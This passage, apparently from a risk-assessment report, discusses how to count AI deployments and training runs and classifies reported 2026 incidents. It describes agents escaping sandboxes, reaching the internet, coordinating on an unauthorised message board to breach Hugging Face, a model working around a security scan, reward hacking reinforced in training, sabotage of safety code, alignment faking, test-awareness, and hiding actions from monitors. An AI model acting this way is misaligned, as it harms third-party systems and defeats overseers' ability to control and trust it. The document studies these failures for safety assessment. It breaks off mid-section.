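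Measuring exposure requires counting both new models and the months they run. Suppose a developer puts four new checkpoints into use each year and runs each for five months, which makes 20 model-months. Each checkpoint has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious incident when staff first use it, and a further 0.2 per cent chance for every month it runs. The expected number of incidents a year is 0.04 from new models and 0.04 from running them, or 0.08 in total. If the developer runs each checkpoint for ten months instead, the total rises to 0.12, although the number of new models is still four.

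If the developer introduces only two checkpoints a year and runs each for ten months, the same method gives 0.02 plus 0.04, or 0.06. This total may be too low, because step hazard in Gan's model depends on the distance travelled, not the number of steps. Two checkpoints that each advance twice as far carry the same step hazard as four smaller ones, which would bring the total back to 0.08. Counting models therefore assumes that new models represent roughly equal advances, and the assessor should record some measure of capability beside each one to check this.

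### 30,000 agents for 30 days

The unit for running time also becomes ambiguous when many copies of a model work at the same time. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents around the clock for 30 days, all on one checkpoint with the same permissions. That is 21.6 million agent-hours (30,000 × 30 × 24), or nearly 2,500 years of work by a single agent, but only one model-month because every agent uses the same model version.

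The 21.6 million figure helps answer questions about the behaviour of this version. If monitors find 54 unauthorised actions, the developer has seen one per 400,000 agent-hours, and it can compare that rate with the next month's if the tasks and the monitoring stay the same. The figure also indicates how much activity the monitors have to cover. But it is almost no help in estimating how often the developer produces misaligned models. All the hours come from one checkpoint, so a month without trouble is only one piece of evidence about the developer's training and checks. That evidence is weaker still if a misaligned model would wait for a better opportunity to misbehave.

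One version is the correct count of the models the developer has put to work. That count alone can't be used to estimate opportunity or damage, because it would still be one if a single employee had used the same checkpoint for an afternoon.

If each of *N* agents independently has a probability *F* of getting past its limits during the month, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*. With an invented *F* of one in a million and 30,000 agents, this is about 3 per cent. But agents that share a model, a task or an environment may not be independent, as Bouke points out. The probability could then lie anywhere between *F* and *N* × *F*, or between one in a million and 3 per cent in this example. At the low end, the agents all fail together or not at all, so any failure would involve all 30,000.

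Agents can also affect one another. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Because the earlier run influenced later ones, counting runs or hours overstates how much independent evidence the test produced.

A count of agent-hours also doesn't show what kind of work the agents did. In the OpenAI cyber test that led to the breach of Hugging Face, agents discussed tasks on a message board they had improvised. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks on the board were among those 198. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. This ratio compares tasks rather than hours, but it suggests that an hour on an impossible task can be far riskier than an hour of ordinary coding. The assessor should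 split agent-hours by task and permissions, much as the analysts of the Surry reactor split its shutdowns into time windows.

Outsiders rarely have data on agent-hours to break down. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses substitutes to turn incident counts into rates, including autonomous miles driven for cars and, for deepfakes, a measure based on the popularity of the main open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. For internal agents, the amount of text processed or computing power used might be a suitable substitute. Popularity would be a poor one, since one team can run more agents than the rest of a company.

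### Tests that count only when they fail

Sealed tests can easily bias the full-exposure count. If a model in a closed sandbox counts as deployed only once it gets out, every sealed test in the count is a failure, because tests that stayed sealed are left out.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 sealed tests in which the model can use tools, and the model escapes in five of them. An assessor who counts a test as a deployment only if the model escapes will record five deployments and five failures, a failure rate of 100 per cent. The correct rate is five in 10,000, or 0.05 per cent. If the developer ran another 90,000 tests without an escape, the assessor's rate would still be 100 per cent.

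The remedy is to count all tool-using runs as exposure from the start, and to treat containment as a barrier, like emergency cooling in a reactor's event tree. Bouke writes the chance of an escape at each attempt as a product:

chance of escape = chance that the agent tries to leave its limits × chance that the boundary lets it through

If the agent tried to get out once in each of 100 of the 10,000 runs and succeeded in five, it tried in 1 per cent of runs and the boundary failed in 5 per cent of attempts. Better training might lower the first rate, and tighter network controls might lower the second. The rates are partly linked, since an agent may try more often in an environment that offers more openings, so the assessor should not assume that either will hold in a very different test.

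A record of escapes alone can't show how often models tried to escape or how well the boundary held. Five escapes could come from five attempts against no boundary at all, or from 5,000 attempts against a boundary that stopped 99.9 per cent of them. Bouke examined 22 incident reports and found that they gave neither the number of attempts before the successful one nor the number blocked. Of the 102 evaluations, only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 12 of those did so only partly. In one study that recorded both, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three.

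Public incident databases also can't show how common failures are. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own counts, because organisations seldom report controls that held. It also counts a whole malware campaign as one record, however many victims there were. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting the missing totals from companies' own audit data, including logs of near misses, which are failures caught in time. Aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses for years.

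A developer can sometimes work out the total number of runs afterwards. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into real organisations' systems in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs.

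Even this total may be too broad. The models got out because a partner's test environment had internet access by mistake, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs took place in environments with that fault. If only 600 did (an invented number), the rate in those environments would be one in 100, and the low overall rate would mostly reflect how rare the fault was. The assessor needs one figure for how often environments had the fault and another for what models did in those environments.

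AISI's rate of ten in 122 is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's six in 141,006, but the two can't be meaningfully compared because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted a wider range of actions. AISI's event tree should leave out the internet barrier, since its setup didn't have one.

### Weighting by reach

Once tests, internal agents and public products are all in the record, it seems wrong to give an hour of each the same importance. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a score for models that developers use internally:

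score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. Reach is the share of users and other systems that the model could affect if it were misaligned, relative to the most widely deployed model in the industry. Mehta's example is a hypothetical research agent with about 400 users, all inside the company. Its reach is 0.15, higher than a sandboxed model's, because it writes to a pipeline that supplies code to the company's products.

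A fully sandboxed model would score almost zero however capable it was. Mehta regards this as a flaw because reach can grow quickly once somebody connects the model to other systems. The proposal therefore sets a small minimum reach for any model above a certain capability, though it doesn't give a number. It also requires a new score whenever reach changes. This seems right in principle. The Anthropic runs above show that an environment can have internet access while everyone responsible for it believes otherwise. With a weight of zero, those runs would have counted as harmless until somebody checked.

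The score helps a regulator decide which models to inspect first. It works poorly as a weight on deployment frequency, because the probability of catastrophe given deployment already reflects a model's reach. If an assessor gives an internal model a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe because few systems depend on it, multiplying its deployment by 0.15 counts its limited reach twice and lowers the estimated risk to 0.15 per cent.

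Two other features would distort a rate over time. Reach is relative, so an internal agent's score would fall if a rival's public model gained users, even if the agent had not changed. Mehta also scores a model at the top of the uncertainty range when its developer discloses little. This gives the developer a good reason to disclose more, but the score is deliberately too high, and an assessor would do better to publish the whole range.

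The frequency should therefore stay unweighted. For a sandboxed model, the chance that containment fails serves the same purpose as Mehta's minimum, and is better where somebody has measured it. If a boundary lets through one attempt in 20, the assessor can use that figure directly. Where nobody has recorded the blocked attempts, a minimum that the assessor admits is arbitrary is still better than zero.

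## Treating training runs as a source of risk

Like a test, a training run can cause harm while it is under way, because the model may damage real systems. Training also changes the model, so staff or customers may end up using one with a disposition that nobody wanted. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) attributes the lag in safety practices partly to risks arising earlier, during development.

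### How a model in training acts on real computers

Most of the danger during training comes from reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for success at tasks. When the tasks involve tools, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The developer picks a batch of tasks that software can mark, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes.
2. The training system starts many copies of the current model on each task, usually in separate sandboxes.
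3. Each copy writes text. When the text contains a command, the surrounding software runs it on an actual computer and returns the result, and the copy writes its next command. This may go on for hundreds of steps.
4. A grader, which can be a program or another AI model, scores the attempt.
5. The training system adjusts the weights so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.
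6. The next round begins with the changed model.

People design the tasks and the grader, but they don't approve each command in step 3, because there are far too many. No one can have judged the version of the model running those commands fit for use, because it didn't exist until the previous round ended. Any safety test the developer has run applies to an earlier version.

The grader may check only the result, not how the model got it. A model that earns a high score in a way its developer didn't intend, such as by finding the answers in a hidden file, is said to be reward hacking. Suppose 16 copies of a model try to fix the same bug, and each scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. In one common method, the system compares each score with the group's average. If three copies fix the bug and a fourth cheats undetected, the average is 0.25, and the system reinforces all four attempts equally,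 by 0.75 each. If the bug is so hard to fix that only the cheat succeeds, the average is 0.0625, and the system reinforces only the cheat, by 0.9375. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the weights don't change, regardless of what the copies did to the computers while trying.

Small boosts to cheating compound over rounds of training. To use invented figures again, if a model cheats once in 1,000 attempts and its odds of cheating rise by 10 per cent each round, it will cheat in about half of its attempts after 72 rounds. A grader that penalises cheating lowers these odds, but only for the kinds of cheating it can detect.

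When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach, it found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model mainly responsible (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The agents mostly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to try similar things in the tests. OpenAI can't be sure, because it had no otherwise identical model trained without the rewards for cheating. It also improved its monitor with hindsight to find this kind of behaviour, so the review is weaker evidence about other kinds.

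### Harm during the run

In December 2025 a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published *Let It Flow*, a technical report on ROME, an AI agent it had trained on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. The company's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, but the violations recurred across several runs, at times when the agent was running code. Without being instructed to do either, the agent had made an unauthorised connection to an outside address and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

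This is one developer's brief account. The team inferred from the records that the behaviour was a side effect of training by reward, but did not establish this by experiment. The account is more useful on detection. A general-purpose firewall flagged the behaviour, which a developer that watched only its training scores could have missed.

OpenAI staff noticed a problem in training early, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. In May and June 2026 the company began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it didn't intend to release. Many of the training environments allowed neither internet access nor communication between agents. The agents nevertheless left one another messages on a shared internal service, starting on 12 May, and reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw examples of both in late May. In early July the agents caused an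 outage. The managers who dealt with it didn't know how significant the messages were, and cyber tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI later found that the worst forms of unauthorised communication had also become more common during a training run. It believes the habit first carried over from other training, in which agents were supposed to work together.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, argued in early August that the key to the Hugging Face incident was that it happened while OpenAI was training a new model. In a fuller account later that month, OpenAI reported that the break-in occurred during testing, but it traced much of the behaviour to training. An assessor who recorded only the stage at which the damage occurred would miss the role of training.

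The clearest case of an incident within a single training run occurred on 20 September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) recounts it from OpenAI's report. An agent in training had to use a stored copy of the web to find information about a person who had published a blog post. When its searches failed, it guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's data. It then got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. It sent the chatbot a trial question and then 18 more. Fourteen of these contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked how to get wider access to the web.

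The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a 30-minute limit for the company's highest-priority alerts. If staff couldn't establish in that time that such an alert was false, they were supposed to pause the activity.

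OpenAI says the grader already penalised this behaviour correctly, whereas the cheating found in the earlier run had earned a reward. A penalty makes an action less likely in later rounds, but it comes after the attempt and so cannot prevent it. Good grading therefore protects a model's future users better than it protects the systems the model can reach during training.

### Misalignment that outlasts the run

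In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), an experiment on how cheating in training affects a model's later behaviour. The researchers took a model trained to predict text and taught it how to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or through its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training programme, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on.

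The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their safety research, in 12 per cent of cases it tried to sabotage the code in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to be aligned while hiding other aims.

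Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer that tested only conversations at the end of the run would have missed the remaining misalignment.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated, but the wider misalignment mostly disappeared. Two runs with the same amount of cheating can therefore produce models with very different dispositions, so an assessor can't use the rate of cheating during a run to predict how the finished model will behave.

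The percentages also don't show how often ordinary training runs at a real developer would create misalignment. The researchers wanted to see what would follow from cheating, so they supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected tasks that made it possible. The experiment is still good evidence that training can create misalignment by this route.

Testing a model after training should catch some of these cases, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting, then tested them in more than 180 environments that differed from those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to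 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

References to being tested also became more common in the models' written reasoning. They increased during ordinary reinforcement learning for capability too, so the safety training was not the only cause. When the researchers altered the reasoning to see whether this awareness affected behaviour, the models acted covertly less often if it included the belief that they were in a test, and more often if it didn't. Some of the thirtyfold fall for o3 may therefore come from the model recognising tests rather than from a lasting change in disposition, but the study couldn't determine how much. This lowers an assessor's detection probability, and a clean result at the end of training may be weaker evidence the longer the model has trained.

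Tests still catch problems. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to exceed its instructions. On both points, the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI found these faults after the model had finished training, so they are part of the risk that remains after a training run ends, even though no customer received the model.

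### How a model in use can shape its successor

A misaligned model can also affect later models that don't share its weights. Companies use existing models to write training examples, grade a new model's attempts, and write the software that runs the training. Each job gives a misaligned model a different way to influence the new one.

If a model writes training examples for its successor, the successor learns to imitate them, including their faults. If it grades the successor's attempts, its scores determine which behaviour training reinforces. Suppose it scores ten million attempts and wrongly approves cheating in one of every 1,000. The successor then receives 10,000 rewards for cheating, although no single score looks unusual. If the model writes code, it could weaken a filter or a monitor so that other faults survive. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment is the closest evidence for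 this last risk, but the experiment measured what the model tried to do, not whether a successor inherited anything.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including data generation and grading, and remove the effects where necessary. Removing the effects is harder than tracing the uses, because deleting bad examples doesn't remove what a successor model has already learned from them. The developer may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again.

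A model that grades another model's attempts during a training run is in internal use, because an automated system relies on its work. An assessor using the internal-use count should include the grader but not the model it grades, which is still in training. If the second model later goes into use and both turn out to be misaligned, the assessor should count two misaligned deployments and link them in the record, because one may have caused the other.

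### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, though OpenAI's pauses are easier to date. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

| Developer and period | What stopped | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | Work resumed in stages; much of Astra's was still paused on 18 August |
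| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | After several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October |

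The September pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and the running of its frontier models, according to a 23 October statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. But OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the September incident.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days, the time from the incident to 1 October. But according to OpenAI's original report, the company stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause everything else. Other runs may have continued for some days after 20 September, so an assessor who deducted 11 days from each of them would probably deduct too much.

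The scope of each pause matters as much as its length. The two-week pause in the summer applied to models that OpenAI intended to deploy, and the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face incident doesn't fit that description. OpenAI quarantined that model's weights, but an assessor can't assume that OpenAI stopped training all its other research models. The September pause did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Journal's report.

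OpenAI's security fixes have had little outside confirmation. Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the training environment. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed what they found. In the same week as the October announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

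### Safety cases and training offline

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

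Under the guidelines, several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each run's safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would consider both in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

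The run of 20 September already had a safety case, which assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Because OpenAI had written it down, the company could at least see which part of the argument had failed and which other runs depended on that part. Thezvi doubts that the proposed practices would be enough, but thinks they would be far better than existing ones if OpenAI carried them out in full.

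All the reviewers named in the guidelines work for the developer, which has commercial reasons to keep training. But a developer that wrote a safety case for every run would have a list of its runs, with dates and safeguards. Publishing even the number of runs would give outsiders information they don't have now.

OpenAI has also changed how it stops a run. IT之家 reports that by November a central control could halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. This addresses the part of the September delay that came from carrying out a stop command, but a person or an automated system still has to decide to give one.

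On 18 November, OpenAI said, as it had in October, that the responsible approach given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security is to train frontier models "with no live internet access". Agents get browsers and programming tools, but they use stored web pages instead of live sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", without explaining what improvement would be enough.

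The agent that reached the chatbot in September was already working with a stored copy of the web. An assessor should therefore treat offline training as a barrier with some probability of failure. It is still a substantial barrier, since OpenAI's attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. However, a model trained only on stored pages may first get access to the live internet when staff start using it, which moves some of the risk from training to internal use.

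### Three ways to count a training run

An assessor can leave training runs out of the count, treat each run as one deployment, or record runs as a separate class of exposure.

Not counting training runs as deployment fits the ordinary meaning of the word. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "development" for designing, training and fine-tuning a system and adding safeguards, and "deployment" for releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Under these definitions, a misaligned model enters the count only if somebody uses it after training. But harm during the training run then falls into the bypass term.

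Counting each run as a deployment includes that harm but makes the total hard to interpret. A run may last an afternoon or several months, and a company can turn one long run into ten by stopping and restarting it. Runs and models also don't match one to one. OpenAI refers to "a training run that contributed to" the research model behind the Hugging Face incident, which suggests the model had more than one run. The company also hopes to produce other models by putting the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra through further reinforcement learning.

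The third treatment measures training runs separately from deployments and gives them their own conditional probability of catastrophe. For example, a hypothetical developer completes 20 training runs in a year, three of which produce misaligned models. It abandons two of these models and uses the third internally, along with four aligned ones.

| Treatment | What the assessor records | Main problem |
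|---|---|---|
| Leave runs out | 1 misaligned deployment among 5 models in use | Omits any harm during the 20 runs |
| Count each run as a deployment | 4 misaligned deployments: 3 runs and 1 internal use | Counts the third model twice |
| Record runs separately | 1 misaligned deployment among 5 models in use, and 3 misaligned models from 20 runs | Needs records that developers rarely publish |

Recording runs separately is the best choice. It leaves the internal-use count unchanged and supplies the training part of the full-exposure count. It also lets an assessor assign training and internal use different chances of catastrophe. The chances probably do differ, because a model in training usually has less access to the company's systems, but nobody has yet checked the version that is acting. Separate records also keep the two abandoned models as evidence of how often the developer's methods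 produce misalignment.

It is still unclear which model the assessor is counting, because the weights change after every round. If each checkpoint put into use counts as one deployment, as it did earlier, a single training run could produce thousands of models, nearly all of them almost identical to the one before. But treating the whole run as one model assumes that it was either misaligned throughout or not at all. In the compounding example above, no single round clearly turns the model into a different one.

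A workable compromise is to divide the run at the checkpoints the developer saves and tests, and to record what happened in each segment. Take a run with six segments of 100,000 attempts each, in which the share of attempts that break a rule doubles from one segment to the next:

| Segment | Share of attempts that break a rule | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 200 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 400 |
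| 4 | 0.8% | 800 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1,600 |
| 6 | 3.2% | 3,200 |
| Whole run | 1.05% | 6,300 |

An assessor estimating the harm done during training needs to know about all 6,300 violations and what the model could reach at the time. The last segment, where the violation rate is three times the average, is a better guide to how the model staff receive will behave. It is only a starting point, because Anthropic's experiment found that the same cheating can produce different dispositions. If staff instead take the checkpoint from the end of segment 3, the later segments are of little use for predicting how that model will behave, but they still count towards the harm of the run.

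The segments should also break wherever the safeguards change. OpenAI's runs had different barriers before and after 1 October 2026, so the earlier escape rate would probably be too high for the later period. If a developer changes the grader partway through, the number of violations counted may fall because the model has improved or because the new grader misses more of them. Running both graders on the same sample of attempts would help separate the two explanations.

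## Classifying the incidents recorded before release

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published accounts of models that had broken into other people's systems, or tried to, during tests and internal work. An assessor can try the counting rules on these cases, but has to classify them first. An incident is an event and a misaligned deployment is a misaligned model in use, so the two counts can differ. A misaligned model can cause several incidents or none, and a well-behaved model can cause one if the test is badly built.

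### A procedure for each incident

The assessor can take every case through the same five steps:

1. Identify the checkpoint, and find out who was using it on the day of the incident and who used it later.
2. Record the stage at which the incident happened: training, testing, internal use or release.
3. Compare the access that the developer or tester meant to give the model with the systems it actually reached.
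4. Grade the evidence that the model was misaligned, as opposed to badly housed.
5. Enter the checkpoint under each counting rule, once only, however many incidents it appears in.

Classifying an incident mostly involves grading the evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's questions for such investigations. Investigators should ask which safeguards were running, how the agent's reasoning changed as it went along, and whether it tried to deceive people. They should also ask whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour.

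The same incident can involve both a faulty set-up and a misaligned model. The faulty set-up explains how the model could reach a system that was supposed to be out of bounds, but not why it carried on after it had good reason to know it had gone too far.

A workable rule is to call the evidence clear if the model went past a limit it knew about, or had strong evidence of, and did so on separate occasions. The evidence is disputed if only one condition holds, or if too little is public to tell. If neither holds, the incident was an ordinary error or a setup fault. Another assessor might set the bar higher or lower, so the grades should appear next to the totals.

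### A model that staff were already using

OpenAI's model for long tasks, whose internal deployment the company paused, is the easiest case to classify. The model had become well known in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry.

In one of the two failures that OpenAI describes in detail, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced one of the six during a test by another company, so the work of an unreleased OpenAI model had reached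 a competitor's model.

In the other failure, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security scan blocked the attempt, the model deliberately worked around the scan, and it wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that this was its purpose.

On its own, the GitHub case would be disputed because the instructions conflicted. Together with the scan, it shows that the model exceeded known limits on separate occasions, so the evidence is clear.

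The GitHub posting happened during an internal evaluation, and only the full-exposure count covers evaluations. But staff were using the model for practical work in the same period, so the checkpoint belongs in the internal-use count. The stage of an incident shows where the problem was found, and the assessor has to establish separately whether the model was in use.

OpenAI then trained the model to keep better track of instructions during long tasks, added a monitor that can pause a session, and restored limited access. Retrained weights count as a new deployment, so there are two deployments to classify. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model, for no good reason, explored its user's other machines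 and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to other employees.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran the replays on the retrained weights, and it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The evidence against the restored version is therefore disputed.

### Two models and hundreds of agents

The Hugging Face breach involved far more agents than any other case. From 7 July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well models exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

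OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 19 July, an alert from OpenAI's monitoring led the company to its own agents.

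An assessor could record the attack as 700 incidents, one incident or two models. For deployment frequency, the count is two models, because every agent ran on one of two sets of weights. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents to a research model that OpenAI calls its highly persistent internal model, and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The number of agents still matters for the conditional catastrophe probability. METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, would probably not have achieved some of what the group did. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

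The number is much less useful for estimating how often the model misbehaves. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. But these agents had already found an unauthorised channel and stayed on it. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents (an invented figure), the 700 attackers would be 2.3 per cent of the total. Neither percentage comes from independent trials.

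#### The research model

OpenAI never intended to release the persistent research model. According to its report, a small number of staff used the model for internal research, so the case counts as internal use even though the breach happened in a test. This classification is somewhat uncertain because "internal research" could mean research on the model itself, and OpenAI redacted part of METR's account of how it trained and used the model. METR also didn't investigate whether the model's output would have been used to train later products.

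The evidence of misalignment is strong. The task instructions allowed only one specified way in, and the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Agents running on the same model had also helped take over a shared internal service during separate tests in late June. OpenAI describes the July actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

#### The released model

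GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify. Customers can use it, but not in the form OpenAI tested. Some of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server or read protected data. But they were a small minority on a board that the research model's agents had set up. METR notes that agents on the board may have treated one another's requests as instructions. Sol might have behaved differently among agents that weren't attacking anyone.

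Sol acted without authorisation in only one run of AISI's test later that month. The evidence is therefore disputed, though an assessor who treats Hugging Face and AISI as separate occasions could reasonably call it clear.

When a released and an unreleased model act together, each keeps its own status. Sol's involvement therefore doesn't add the research model to the release-only count, and Sol still counts in full even though it did only a small part of the damage.

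OpenAI's report also describes a third model, which wasn't involved in the attack. On 19 July, in another evaluation, agents running on this internal-only model used material that the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI doesn't plan to release this model either, and the report gives much less detail on it. The evidence is disputed, and it is unknown whether staff used the model for practical work.

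#### How far to trust the investigation

METR's findings are the best outside evidence on any of these incidents. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models.

METR's investigators had too much material to read by hand and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. METR warns that Sol made errors the investigators may have missed, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and could have misled them. Agents had disguised actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique. The investigators could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

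The agreed scope also left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and how well the safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the inquiry covered only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but nearly everything it read dates from 7 July or later.

The evidence for the earlier events is therefore mainly OpenAI's own account, which is unfavorable to the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, for example, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that nobody needed to stop it.

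### A contractor's mistake

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, all in tests that the same outside company built. Anthropic names that company as Irregular for the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, and it didn't list the systems the model was allowed to target.

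Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that view and now finds two forms of misalignment alongside the misconfiguration: biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish the task. It also regrets relying so much on what the models had written about their own beliefs. An assessor who classified the incidents in July would have recorded no misaligned models, so each classification needs a date and may need revising.

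The change came largely from experiments on the transcripts. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet in its reasoning as a simulation.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and they classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent that way. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it acted in much the same way. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when a message stated outright that the host was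 live on the public internet.

In a simulated test with a similar fault, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The exact rates may not carry over to real systems, because the tests were simulated and partly graded by other AI models. But together with AISI's separate test, the results make the evidence against Mythos 5 clear.

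The other three models are less certain:

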